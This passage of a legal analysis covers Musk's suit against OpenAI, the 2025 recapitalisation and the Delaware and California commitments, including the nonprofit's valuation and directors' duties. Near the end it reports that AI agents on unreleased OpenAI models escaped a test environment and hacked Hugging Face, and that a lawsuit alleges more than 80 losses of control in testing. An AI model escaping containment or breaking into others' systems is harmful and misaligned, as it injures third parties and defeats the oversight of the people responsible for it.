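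The judge wrote that the equities would "certainly tip towards plaintiffs" if there was a trust and OpenAI was breaching it. Because Altman and Brockman had made "foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves, she saw nothing unfair in temporarily holding them to the existing structure, as long as the case moved quickly.

Her reasoning on irreparable harm is harder to follow. Musk's lawyers argued that donors should not get tax deductions for gifts that a nonprofit can then put to profit-making uses. The judge agreed that using the public's money to fund such a conversion causes "significant and irreparable harm". But under the *Winter* test, the harm must fall on the plaintiff, and misuse of a tax subsidy mainly harms taxpayers. Courts also usually treat a loss as reparable if money can make up for it. A better argument might have been that a completed conversion would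 be very hard to undo, which persuaded the judge in the Hershey case.

On 10 February 2025, the week after the hearing, Musk and a group of investors offered about $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets. OpenAI's lawyers called the offer inconsistent with his claim that nobody should transfer those assets. The judge did not need to rely on the offer, but wrote that it "does undermine the claim of irreparable harm".

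The judge did not explain why a toss-up failed the sliding-scale test. An even chance of success seems to raise a serious question, and she had found that a brief delay would do OpenAI no injustice. The most likely explanation is that she had made every other factor depend on whether a trust existed. Fairness can make up for a weak claim only if the plaintiff can show it independently of that claim, and Musk's arguments about fairness, harm and the public interest all assumed that the disputed trust existed.

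### The offer of a fast trial

After refusing the injunction, Gonzalez Rogers offered to try the trust claim, and possibly the related contract claims, in autumn 2025 and leave all the other claims for later. She cited the public interest and the "potential for harm if a conversion contrary to law occurred". Otherwise, she expected that the whole case would not be ready until 2027 or 2028.

The judge's offer of an expedited trial was sensible because the case was evenly balanced. An injunction would have stopped OpenAI's plan on evidence that might prove inadequate, and an ordinary timetable might have let OpenAI finish restructuring before anyone decided whether it was allowed to. In April the judge divided the claims into two phases and put the trust claim in the first. The trial date slipped to March 2026, and the jury gave its verdict that May.

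### How strong a signal the ruling was

The Obsolete Newsletter argued that the ruling, which many headlines reported as a defeat for Musk, was closer to a warning to OpenAI. It argued that the judge had gone out of her way to signal that the conversion might violate OpenAI's charitable purpose, and that she would have granted the injunction if Musk had clearly had standing.

Michael Dorff, a specialist in business law at UCLA, told the newsletter that the ruling was "a big win for Musk" because a pending trial made it harder for OpenAI to go ahead with the restructuring. He also doubted the plan itself because OpenAI's original purpose was still relevant, whereas the March of Dimes had moved on to other work only after polio was nearly eradicated. A former OpenAI employee estimated that Musk had a more than 75 per cent chance of winning on the merits if he had standing. The employee added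 that the directors were now on notice of serious legal doubt about the plan and might be personally liable if they went ahead.

In a footnote to the March 2025 ruling, Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk's standing on the trust claim was sufficient for the purposes of the motion, and she defended that holding at length in January 2026. He lost on other claims because of standing, but the obstacle on the trust claim was whether a trust existed, which is part of the merits. She italicised "if" when writing about what would follow "if a trust was created". She did not decide whether the December plan would breach such a trust.

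In her next ruling on 1 May 2025, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) recalled that the "toss-up" was whether OpenAI had made legally binding promises. She dismissed the claim that the emails formed an express contract, but let Musk pursue claims of an implied contract and fraud alongside the trust claim. Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School had told Meyer that without a binding contract a donor cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert. That view is too sweeping, because a donor can create a trust without a contract, but Tewari was right that the promises were the weak point in Musk's case.

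The newsletter's reading is more persuasive about the ruling's practical effects. The judge did not have to offer a fast trial, and her remark about the public's money was not expressly conditional. After the ruling, OpenAI's directors had to plan for a trial that might end in an order to undo the restructuring.

The attorneys general also had a stronger case than Musk under the ruling. Musk had to show that his own gifts created a trust. An attorney general could instead rely on the broader California rule in *Queen of Angels*, which covers all of a charity's property, and would not need Musk's emails. The judge's comments on fairness and the public interest would also apply more directly to such a case. The attorney general would still have to prove a breach, and OpenAI could dispute whether California law governed the question.

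### Former employees oppose the plan

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented them, according to Goldman's *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2025). The former employees argued that removing the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025).

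Their brief could have helped show what OpenAI told its own people. They described nonprofit control as a crucial part of OpenAI's strategy, a means of attracting and keeping talent, and a "fundamental safeguard" against straying from the mission. The *Queen of Angels* court used this kind of conduct to interpret broad charitable purposes.

Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief, writing on 1 May that it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions then before her. On a motion to dismiss, a judge asks whether the plaintiff's allegations would support a claim if they were true, so new factual evidence from outsiders is usually not considered. She did not rule on whether the former employees were right.

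### The May 2025 revision

Four days later, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, controlling the PBC as well as owning a large stake in it. The rest of the December plan for the company did not change.

The board's chair, Bret Taylor, attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. He did not mention the lawsuit. The timing makes it plausible that the prospect of a trial also influenced the board, but nothing OpenAI published confirms this. The attorneys general had more direct leverage because they could reject the plan and sue.

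In the announcement, Altman defended ending the profit caps. He wrote that they had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but did not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition makes it less likely that OpenAI alone will earn an enormous fortune, but it does not explain why the nonprofit should give up its claim to that fortune if OpenAI earns it anyway. Altman answered that the nonprofit would own an amount of stock that independent advisers would support, and that the stock's value would grow with the company. The revision therefore settled who would control the company but not how much stock the nonprofit would receive for giving up its claim.

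On 15 May OpenAI's lawyers defended the revised plan in a letter to California's attorney general. The nonprofit alone would appoint the public benefit corporation's directors, and it could remove them at any time for any reason. The company could not be sold or change its mission without the nonprofit's consent. The lawyers concluded that the plan was neither a sale nor a conversion, and that earlier disputes over nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies were irrelevant. They argued that Musk's $97.4 billion bid was not useful evidence of value, because the nonprofit was no longer giving up control.

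OpenAI's lawyers accused the petitioners of misconceptions for writing that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The accusation was unfair because the petition was dated 9 April, when the December plan was still OpenAI's public position. The lawyers also quoted the former employees' praise of the existing structure as evidence that it had served the mission. The praise supports OpenAI's defense of the 2019 structure, but the former employees were arguing against replacing that structure.

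The lawyers were more candid about money in the letter. They wrote that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of the structure, and that those who did invest had done so on the condition that it change soon. This is good evidence that OpenAI needed to do something. It also shows that the board was negotiating the charity's future under pressure from investors whose money it needed, much as St. David's had needed HCA's.

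### Whether the revision answered Musk's claim

Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, immediately called the revised plan a "transparent dodge", saying that charitable assets had already gone to private persons and would continue to do so (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Says OpenAI Reform Proposal 'Changes Nothing'*, 2025). He also objected that OpenAI would still be developing closed-source AI for the benefit of Altman, investors and Microsoft (Reuters, *Elon Musk to go ahead with lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2025). Musk filed an amended complaint on 22 May, and his lawyers later called the change a "cosmetic restructuring".

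The revision was more than cosmetic. It let the nonprofit dismiss the company's whole board, whereas the December plan would have made the nonprofit a shareholder in a company that someone else ran. This was the most important term for anyone mainly worried about who would control AGI.

But Musk was suing over more than control. The revision did not address the other condition he said he had attached to his gifts, that OpenAI be open source, and it could not undo the 2019 transfer of staff and intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Keeping the nonprofit in control weakened the case for an emergency order against a future conversion, but Musk could still claim that OpenAI had breached a trust years earlier.

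In October 2025, OpenAI asked for judgment without a trial in Musk's suit. It argued that he had no standing, that his gifts created no trust, that nobody had defrauded him and that several of his claims were filed too late. The revised plan was not its main defense, and its list of issues for the judge did not include whether that plan had resolved the dispute.

Toberoff took the same position after the recapitalisation closed later that month, on terms both attorneys general had negotiated. They "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", he said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers sent the trust claim to trial. She described it as an allegation that OpenAI had effectively become a for-profit, closed-source entity. Her reasoning on that claim did not mention the nonprofit's decision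 to keep control.

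## The Delaware and California reviews of the 2025 recapitalisation

While Musk's suit awaited trial, the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the recapitalisation, and on 28 October 2025 both announced that they would not object. In return, OpenAI made about 20 commitments, which are now the most detailed legal link between the company and the mission. No judge approved the commitments, and no court has ruled on whether the recapitalisation breached the mission.

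### How the two offices reviewed the plan

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represented the nonprofit's beneficiaries. She opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to become a PBC, and finished it just over a year later. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, her office hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company. That was a sensible precaution, since the board in the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat case had relied on an adviser who stood to earn most of his fee only if a sale closed. Jennings's announcement does not give Moelis's conclusions, so outsiders cannot check them.

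Rob Bonta's authority came from California's charity supervision statute, which makes the attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts, holding charities to their articles and protecting their assets. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025), Bonta described a year-and-a-half investigation of OpenAI's first plan and then the revised one. According to the opening paragraph of the memorandum of understanding that he and OpenAI signed (California Department of Justice, 2025), OpenAI gave formal notice of the deal on 10 and 13 October 2025. The agreement followed two weeks later, so most of the bargaining had presumably happened before the notice.

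The two attorneys general could threaten to sue, which gave them considerable leverage because OpenAI's recent investors could ask for their money back if the restructuring took too long. Neither had the kind of approval power that a New York judge has over the sale of a charity's main asset. Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general for OpenAI's decision in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control.

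Delaware's review ended with a statement of no objection, in which the attorney general said she would not oppose the deal if certain conditions were met. California's ended with an agreement between the state and the nonprofit. Neither document is a court judgment, so breaking a condition would not put OpenAI in contempt of court. An attorney general who thinks OpenAI has broken one must first sue and prove it.

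### What OpenAI agreed to

The first 21 of the 28 clauses in California's memorandum contain the commitments. Delaware's statement has parallel paragraphs for most of these commitments, and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites them alongside California's clauses.

| What the conditions protect | What OpenAI agreed to | California clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment power | While it holds the Class N stock, the nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The PBC needs its written approval to change the PBC's mission or governance guidelines, sell the company or material assets, issue more Class N stock, create most kinds of new stock that vote on directors, or amend its certificate or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the Class N stock. | 2, 7 |
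| Mission | The PBC's mission is identical to the nonprofit's. The PBC publishes the OpenAI Charter as its principles for carrying out the mission. The nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, the mission and the public, and must make the nonprofit follow its certificate. | 3–6 |
| Safety | The PBC's directors consider only the mission on safety and security. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions in this area and can halt a release. Its chair is not a PBC director but may attend all PBC board meetings. OpenAI keeps working to reduce risks to teenagers and others. | 8–12 |
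| Access to technology | The PBC gives the nonprofit the research, models, staff and support it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what it needs, the nonprofit's board decides. | 13 |
| Independence | Within a year, a second director serves only on the nonprofit's board. Most PBC directors are independent, and only independent directors sit on the audit, pay and nominating committees. Directors on both boards take annual training in their duties. | 14–16, 21 |
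| Reporting | The PBC publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Nonprofit directors meet California officials twice a year, and PBC executives meet them quarterly. The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice of certain changes and pays for the state's experts. | 17–20 |
| Location | Both headquarters stay in California, subject to the mission and the directors' duties. | 1 |

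Only California's memorandum contains the promise about headquarters. It also opens with several paragraphs about jobs, tax revenue and OpenAI's excitement about its home state. Critics of the Hershey ruling objected to this kind of bargaining, in which an attorney general uses a charity to protect the local economy. It probably did little harm here, because the promise doesn't apply if the mission requires a move.

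Only the nonprofit can appoint directors, but both it and the stockholders can remove them. According to *Not For Private Gain*'s statement, the PBC's certificate lets stockholders do so by a two-thirds vote, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit's own shares make such a vote harder to win.

The Charter matters because in it OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions". But the California text requires the PBC only to publish the Charter, and describes it as the principles the PBC "will use". Not For Private Gain argues that the promise to stop and assist would bind the company only if it were in the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

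Some of the most important terms are in documents that OpenAI has not published. A September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board defines the SSC's powers, and a separate contract gives the committee its approval right over the PBC. Without these documents, outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security".

### What California could enforce

Bonta's office and the nonprofit are the parties to the memorandum. Many of the promises concern the PBC's conduct, but the PBC did not sign separately. The memorandum defines "OpenAI" as the nonprofit and its subsidiaries, and the nonprofit appoints the PBC's whole board, so it should be able to make the PBC comply. A judge might still have to order the nonprofit to use that control rather than order the PBC directly. A lawyer from a subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, signed for the nonprofit, which gives some reason to doubt that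 the charity bargained independently of its business.

Under clause 19, the nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- an amendment that ends its sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces the Class N rights
- moving either headquarters out of California

The 21-day notice period does not begin until the notice includes all the material facts. Even so, Bonta accepted a right to notice when he might have asked for a right to refuse. If he objected to a change, he would have three weeks to persuade a judge to stop it. In the Hershey case, the attorney general obtained a temporary ban about six weeks after the trustees announced that they were seeking bids. Three weeks is enough time for an emergency application, but not much time to analyse a deal involving a company of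 OpenAI's size.

Some important changes do not require this notice. The PBC needs the nonprofit's approval to sell material assets, but clause 19 requires notice to California only if the sale amounts to a change of control. The nonprofit can sell its own ordinary shares without telling the state. It must give "advance notice" of material changes to the SSC's authority, but clause 11 does not specify how far in advance.

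Clause 2 also leaves the decision to relinquish the Class N stock, "if ever", to the nonprofit's board. The nonprofit's control lasts only "so long as" it holds that stock, and the vetoes in clause 7 would end at the same time. Giving up the stock would presumably require 21 days' notice as a change of control, although the memorandum does not define that term. It would not require California's consent, a judge's approval or any payment to the nonprofit. An attorney general could still sue the directors for failing in their duty to the mission, and *Queen of Angels* might support such a suit in California. But the suit would rest on general charity law, and the memorandum would add little to it.

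The protection for the nonprofit's own mission is indirect. Under clause 3, the wording in the nonprofit's certificate "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization", which does not clearly rule out a later amendment, and the notice requirement covers only the PBC's mission. But the two missions must be identical, so the nonprofit could hardly change its own without also changing the PBC's, which would require notice.

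Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the nonprofit has agreed to that court's jurisdiction, so California won't have to argue about whether it can sue a Delaware corporation there. But the memorandum sets no penalties and does not provide for undoing the recapitalisation, so a judge would have to choose the remedy. A judge could easily order OpenAI to publish a report or appoint a director, but would find it harder to enforce a promise to "continue to undertake measures" that protect teenagers, or to have "robust" guidelines. Under clause 15, the PBC's board decides for itself whether a director has a relationship that compromises his or her judgment. Donors, employees and members of the public are not parties, so they probably cannot sue under the memorandum.

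The memorandum has no expiry date and neither side can end it alone, so OpenAI cannot get out of it just by waiting for a new attorney general. But a new attorney general could agree with OpenAI to end it, without a hearing or an announcement.

Bonta's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given him accurate information with no material omissions, and on no material change making that information out of date. If OpenAI misled him, he can still object. His ability to do so is mainly a deterrent, because an objection now would mean asking a judge to unwind a company in which investors have since agreed to put more than $100 billion.

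Under its remaining terms, the agreement does not determine either side's rights in any other transaction or litigation, and Bonta waived nothing. OpenAI therefore cannot present the agreement as a finding that the company behaved properly in 2019, or as an answer to Musk's claims. California also remained free to sue OpenAI on other grounds, which it did a year later.

Despite these weaknesses, Not For Private Gain suggested that the conditions might bring more supervision in practice than the old structure. State officials have narrower authority than under the 2019 arrangement, but they now have regular meetings and can check specific promises.

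### Whether the nonprofit got fair value

Jennings named fair financial treatment of the nonprofit as one of her aims. In his agreement, Bonta relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, and did not make that finding himself. The New York statute in the hospital case is stricter because it requires terms to be both fair and reasonable.

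The nonprofit received about 26 per cent of the PBC's shares, worth roughly $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. This was much larger than the stake under discussion in January 2025, which newspapers reported at about $30 billion, or between 9 and 19 per cent depending on the valuation. Before the exchange, the nonprofit reportedly held about 2 per cent, worth $10 billion at the $500 billion valuation, and the residual, its right to everything above the investors' caps. It therefore received about $120 billion in shares, plus a warrant for more, for the rest of what it gave up.

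Whether that was enough depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the nonprofit would have received 2 per cent of the first $250 billion in payouts under the old structure, and all payouts beyond that. OpenAI's representative gave $250 billion as the minimum figure for the caps. Under the new structure, the nonprofit receives 26 per cent however large the payouts are.

| Total payouts over the company's life | Nonprofit's share, old structure | Nonprofit's share, new structure without the warrant |
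|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $4 billion | $52 billion |
| $331 billion | $86 billion | $86 billion |
| $500 billion | $255 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $755 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,755 billion | $1,300 billion |

On these assumptions, the nonprofit gains from the exchange if OpenAI pays out less than about $331 billion and loses if it pays out more. The break-even point is always about 1.32 times the total of the caps, so caps totalling $1 trillion would raise it to about $1.3 trillion. If OpenAI paid out either $200 billion or $5 trillion, the old claim would be worth more if the chance of the larger payout were above about 1.4 per cent.

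However, the calculation makes the deal look worse for the nonprofit than it was. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received most of its money after investors had been paid, and money received later is worth less. The caps on investors' returns were also growing, so more would have gone to investors first. OpenAI's best reply is that with the caps in place it might never have raised the capital to earn such large profits, because investors had made new funding conditional on a change of structure. A fair valuation would have to estimate how likely OpenAI was to raise that capital under the old structure, and neither OpenAI nor the attorneys general have published such a valuation.

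The warrant restores some of the lost upside. Its trigger is a tenfold rise in the PBC's share price over 15 years, or growth of about 16.6 per cent a year. If the company issued no new shares, it would then be worth about $5 trillion. OpenAI describes the additional equity as "significant" but has not disclosed the number of shares. In the last row of the table, the nonprofit would need a further 69 per cent of the company to be as well off as before. Investors would be unlikely to agree to that. The founders designed the residual for extreme success, and the warrant probably does not replace it in that case. Not For Private Gain also objects that the warrant rewards the nonprofit for rapid growth and could bias the SSC when it decides whether to release a model.

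Another comparison is the $97.4 billion bid that Musk's group made in February 2025. Eight months later, the nonprofit held shares worth a third more than the bid and had kept the control that Musk wanted to buy, but OpenAI's value had risen in the meantime. The bid was about 29 per cent of the $340 billion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly raising money at the time, slightly above the 26 per cent the nonprofit eventually received. The bidder was also a competitor suing OpenAI, so the offer is weak evidence either way.

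Buyers usually pay a premium for control. Hershey's share price rose by about a quarter on the news that its trust might sell. A quarter of the nonprofit's $130 billion stake would be about $32 billion, and a quarter of the whole $500 billion company would be $125 billion. Robert Weissman estimated in 2024, when OpenAI was worth $157 billion, that control was worth at least $30 billion. Scaled to a $500 billion company, his estimate would be about $96 billion. The December 2024 plan gave up the nonprofit's control, so the nonprofit should have received a premium for it on top of the value of its shares.

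The nonprofit kept the Class N stock in October 2025, so investors did not owe it most of that premium. But it gave up some control. It managed the whole business under the 2019 structure, whereas now it chooses directors and approves safety decisions. It also gave up its reserved right to govern AGI, which the older Microsoft licences had excluded. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new terms Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. OpenAI has not said what it thought these losses were worth.

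The nonprofit's shares have gained value since the exchange. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. At that price, the nonprofit's original 26 per cent was worth about $190 billion. Unless the nonprofit received new shares, the investment would have reduced its stake to about 22.6 per cent. A court using New York's test would judge the price on the facts when the parties signed, so the later rise in value does not make the exchange unfair. But the rise does bring OpenAI closer to the outcomes in which the nonprofit's old claim would have been worth more.

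### Why officials and critics judged it differently

Weissman, of Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Not For Private Gain called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the original proposal. Its main criticism of the safety clause was that commercial interests can still compete with the mission in decisions the clause doesn't cover, such as lobbying.

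Bonta replied that the concessions he had obtained ensured that OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose and put safety first. Jennings said OpenAI had committed to a structure "that requires primacy for safety and security". She told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy" about going to court. OpenAI said the shares and warrant would make the nonprofit the largest single long-term beneficiary of the company's success.

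Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. The officials compared the result with the December 2024 plan, while the critics compared it with the 2019 structure. Charity law seems to favour the critics' comparison, because the December plan never took effect and the nonprofit still had its old rights when it made the exchange. The officials' comparison is more useful for judging how well they negotiated. They had to weigh an agreement they were sure of getting against a lawsuit they might lose.

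### The first year under the conditions

OpenAI met the deadline for a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. In July 2026 it added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its own board only. Two of the 11 directors then served only on the nonprofit's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign web page, which calls this "the bare minimum".

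Earlier that month, Not For Private Gain (2026) had assessed 20 commitments. It found that five had been met and presumed that eight more had been, mostly because it had no public evidence of a breach. It listed three as potentially breached: that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety matters, that the nonprofit receive resources, and that most PBC directors be independent. It considered the others partly met, uncertain or not yet due. These are advocates' judgments, but the number of presumptions shows how little an outsider can check. The PBC had not yet published its first annual report, which the group expected soon after the anniversary, though the memorandum sets no date for it.

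Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the nonprofit had no chief executive. The memorandum requires the PBC to supply what the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision on what that is. The memorandum does not require the nonprofit to staff the SSC properly, although *OpenAI Report Card* claims that it does. If the SSC is short of staff, the nonprofit's directors may be at fault for not asking the PBC for more.

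The memorandum also sets no minimum for charitable spending. In March 2026 the nonprofit said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Not For Private Gain values the nonprofit's stake at close to $200 billion, so the planned spending is about 0.5 per cent of it, whereas a private foundation would have to spend about 5 per cent. The pace of spending matters if the value of the shares is meant to compensate the public for the lost residual.

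There is better evidence that the nonprofit uses its safety powers. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified at the 2026 trial that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had resisted. His testimony weakens Weissman's claim that the nonprofit never imposes its values, although the reasons for the delays are not public.

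The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, raised harder questions about what the PBC's directors knew. AI agents running on unreleased OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. In late June its responders had linked suspicious agent activity to the test but advised that stopping it was not required. It is not publicly known whether the SSC heard about these warning signs. The attack alone does not prove a breach of the safety clause, which governs what the directors may consider rather than how well staff run tests.

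Delaware and California both investigated and served subpoenas. The California Department of Justice announced its subpoena at the end of September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Baker (2026) reported Delaware's in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and putting growth ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he wants a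 judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than its charity supervision statute, probably because those laws offer clearer remedies, including civil penalties. To prove a breach of the safety clause, Bonta would have to show that directors had considered something other than the mission. The suit could therefore change how OpenAI tests its models without settling whether the company kept its 2025 promises. It also casts doubt on whether the reporting conditions work. OpenAI had promised California "timely information" about its operations through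 regular meetings, but Bonta says the company "thwarted" his investigation and answered his subpoenas mostly with material that was already public.

A stock-market listing would also put pressure on the conditions. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, so the public cannot see how the filing describes the conditions. Fortune (2026) reported the company's value at the time as $852 billion. Another 2026 document for investors listed the company's unusual structure under the nonprofit as a risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. OpenAI said that document was a standard legal disclosure unrelated to a listing.

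A July commentary in Fortune (2026) predicted that many investors would be surprised to learn that the nonprofit could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. Some might then press the nonprofit to give up its Class N stock. The memorandum leaves that decision to the nonprofit's directors.

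## Directors' duties and real control in the recapitalised OpenAI

Delaware law governs how the nonprofit's directors use its Class N stock and what they may do if investors press them to give it up. Their position is awkward because nine of the 11 also sit on the PBC's board, where they have different duties. No court has interpreted either board's duties or ruled on whether the restructuring breached the mission, so the guidance comes from statutes and from cases about other organisations.

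### What the nonprofit's directors owe

*Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision, concerns the "special duty" of those who run a charitable corporation. Delaware's attorney general had challenged a stock deal between a family foundation and a company connected with the family. The court judged the deal by corporate law, which allows a director to deal with the charity on fair terms, rather than by the stricter law of trusts, which generally forbids a trustee from doing so. It also declined to second-guess the wisdom of decisions that are valid on their face.

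But that deference does not cover an action that clearly threatens the charity's goals. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* used this rule against the December 2024 plan, calling the removal of the nonprofit's control a "palpable and identifiable threat" to its purpose. The rule would also apply to a later decision to surrender the Class N stock. The directors would still get the usual deference on most everyday choices, such as whether a new model needs six weeks of testing or ten.

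The special duty is to advance the charity's goals and protect its assets, and for OpenAI the two can conflict. Most of the nonprofit's wealth is stock in the PBC, so anything that slows the company down also makes the charity poorer. The duty is probably best read as putting the goals first, since a charity holds assets to pursue its goals. But a director who wanted to avoid a delay could still appear responsible by citing the need to protect the assets.

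### What the PBC's directors owe

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation have less freedom to put the public first. *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) concerned craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements that its two controlling stockholders ran largely as a community service. eBay owned about 28 per cent. When eBay launched a competing site, the two men adopted measures to dilute its stake and stop anyone from later buying control and changing how craigslist worked. Chancellor William Chandler struck down both measures, even though the two men held most of the shares. He held that directors who choose the for-profit form must promote the corporation's value for its stockholders and cannot defend a policy of openly refusing to do so.

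If OpenAI had become an ordinary corporation, a minority investor could have challenged a decision to give up profit for humanity's sake, even if the nonprofit fully supported it. The PBC form removes most of that risk. Section 365(a) of Delaware's corporation law requires directors to balance the interests of stockholders, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit. Section 365(b) makes that duty easy to satisfy, because a balancing decision stands if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it.

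This test protects a board that favours profit as much as one that favours the mission. Fried and Reiter (*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, 2026) point out that neither the statute nor the courts have specified what directors should do when the three interests conflict. Before the recapitalisation, *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* (Tech Policy Press) warned that a PBC's directors may choose profit over purpose even if a nonprofit appointed them.

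Andrew Goldblatt of UCLA makes the criticism more precise in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract LexBlog reproduces. Delaware's legislature designed the PBC for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, so the law protects directors who depart from profit. OpenAI started with a mission, and the same law now protects directors who depart from that mission. Goldblatt adds that section 102(b)(7), which lets a corporation free its directors from paying damages for careless decisions, protects exactly the decisions that someone ought to police. A director who honestly but carelessly failed to weigh the mission would therefore probably owe no damages.

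### The safety clause

Both attorneys general required a clause in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that limits what OpenAI's directors may consider. On "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", the directors "must solely consider the Mission" and may not consider stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. A director who complies does not breach any fiduciary duty and is not liable for complying.

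The clause relies on section 141(a), under which the board manages a corporation except where the statute or the certificate provides otherwise. Founders often use that exception to move a power from the board to someone else. This clause leaves the power with the board but limits what the directors may consider when they use it.

A stockholder could argue that the clause goes too far, because section 365(a) requires balancing and a certificate may not contradict the statute. OpenAI's lawyers seem to have expected this argument. As Fried and Reiter quote it, the clause opens by stating that the board has already "considered the appropriate balance" of the three interests. OpenAI could therefore reply that it struck the balance in favour of safety once, in advance, and that everyone who bought shares knew the result. That seems a good answer, although no judge has ruled on it.

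The definition of the mission may cause more trouble. The certificate commits the PBC to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including by conducting and/or funding" AI research. Developing the technology safely appears only in the next sentence, as something the corporation "may" support. A director who considers only the mission could therefore honestly conclude that a risky model should be released because it would do more good than harm. The clause prevents directors from weighing money in that decision but does not require them to be cautious.

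The clause also leaves most business decisions to ordinary balancing. Prices, advertising, the choice of customers and the terms on which poor countries get access all affect who benefits from AGI, but they are not obviously safety issues. The memorandum with the California Attorney General does bring every SSC decision within the clause, because it counts them all as safety matters. The committee may therefore be able to settle a dispute over whether something is a safety issue by making a decision about it, provided the decision is within its powers.

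### The SSC's right of approval and the Moelis case

Because the SSC belongs to the nonprofit, its right to approve the PBC's safety decisions comes from a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC. When OpenAI signed this contract, Delaware lawyers still disagreed about whether a corporation may promise an outsider that kind of veto.

The argument came from a suit by a pension fund that owned shares in Moelis & Company, the investment bank that Delaware's attorney general later hired for the OpenAI review. In 2014 the bank had signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis. According to Quimbee's *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co*, the agreement required the board to get his approval before taking virtually any action, and in effect let him choose a majority of the directors. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, held the main restrictions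 void under section 141(a) because they took management away from the board.

Many companies had similar agreements, and Delaware's legislature acted within months. Section 122(18), in force since August 2024, lets a corporation contract with current or prospective stockholders to limit its own actions or to require someone's consent before it acts. The corporation must receive some consideration, and the contract may not include any term that would be unlawful in a certificate of incorporation.

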